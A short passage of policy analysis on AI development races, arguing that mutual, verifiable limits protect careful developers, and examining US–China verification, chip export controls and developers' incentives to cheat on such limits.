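Mutual, verified limits are a better answer. If every leading developer has to wait, and each can check that the others are waiting, careful developers don't fall behind the rest. This protects them only from competitors covered by the agreement, since a developer outside it gains when the others stop.

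To hedge against failure, IFP recommends that the United States prepare verification measures with China while tightening controls on chips and chip-making equipment, preserving an American lead that would provide more time. These aims conflict because a country whose rival is openly trying to hold it back has more reason to suspect the rival's inspectors, as Iraq did.

Mutual limits also would not make funders more patient. The developer in the invented example slightly preferred to release now even without a rival, so it would still have some incentive to cheat unless its funders were willing to wait longer or an accident would do it more harm.
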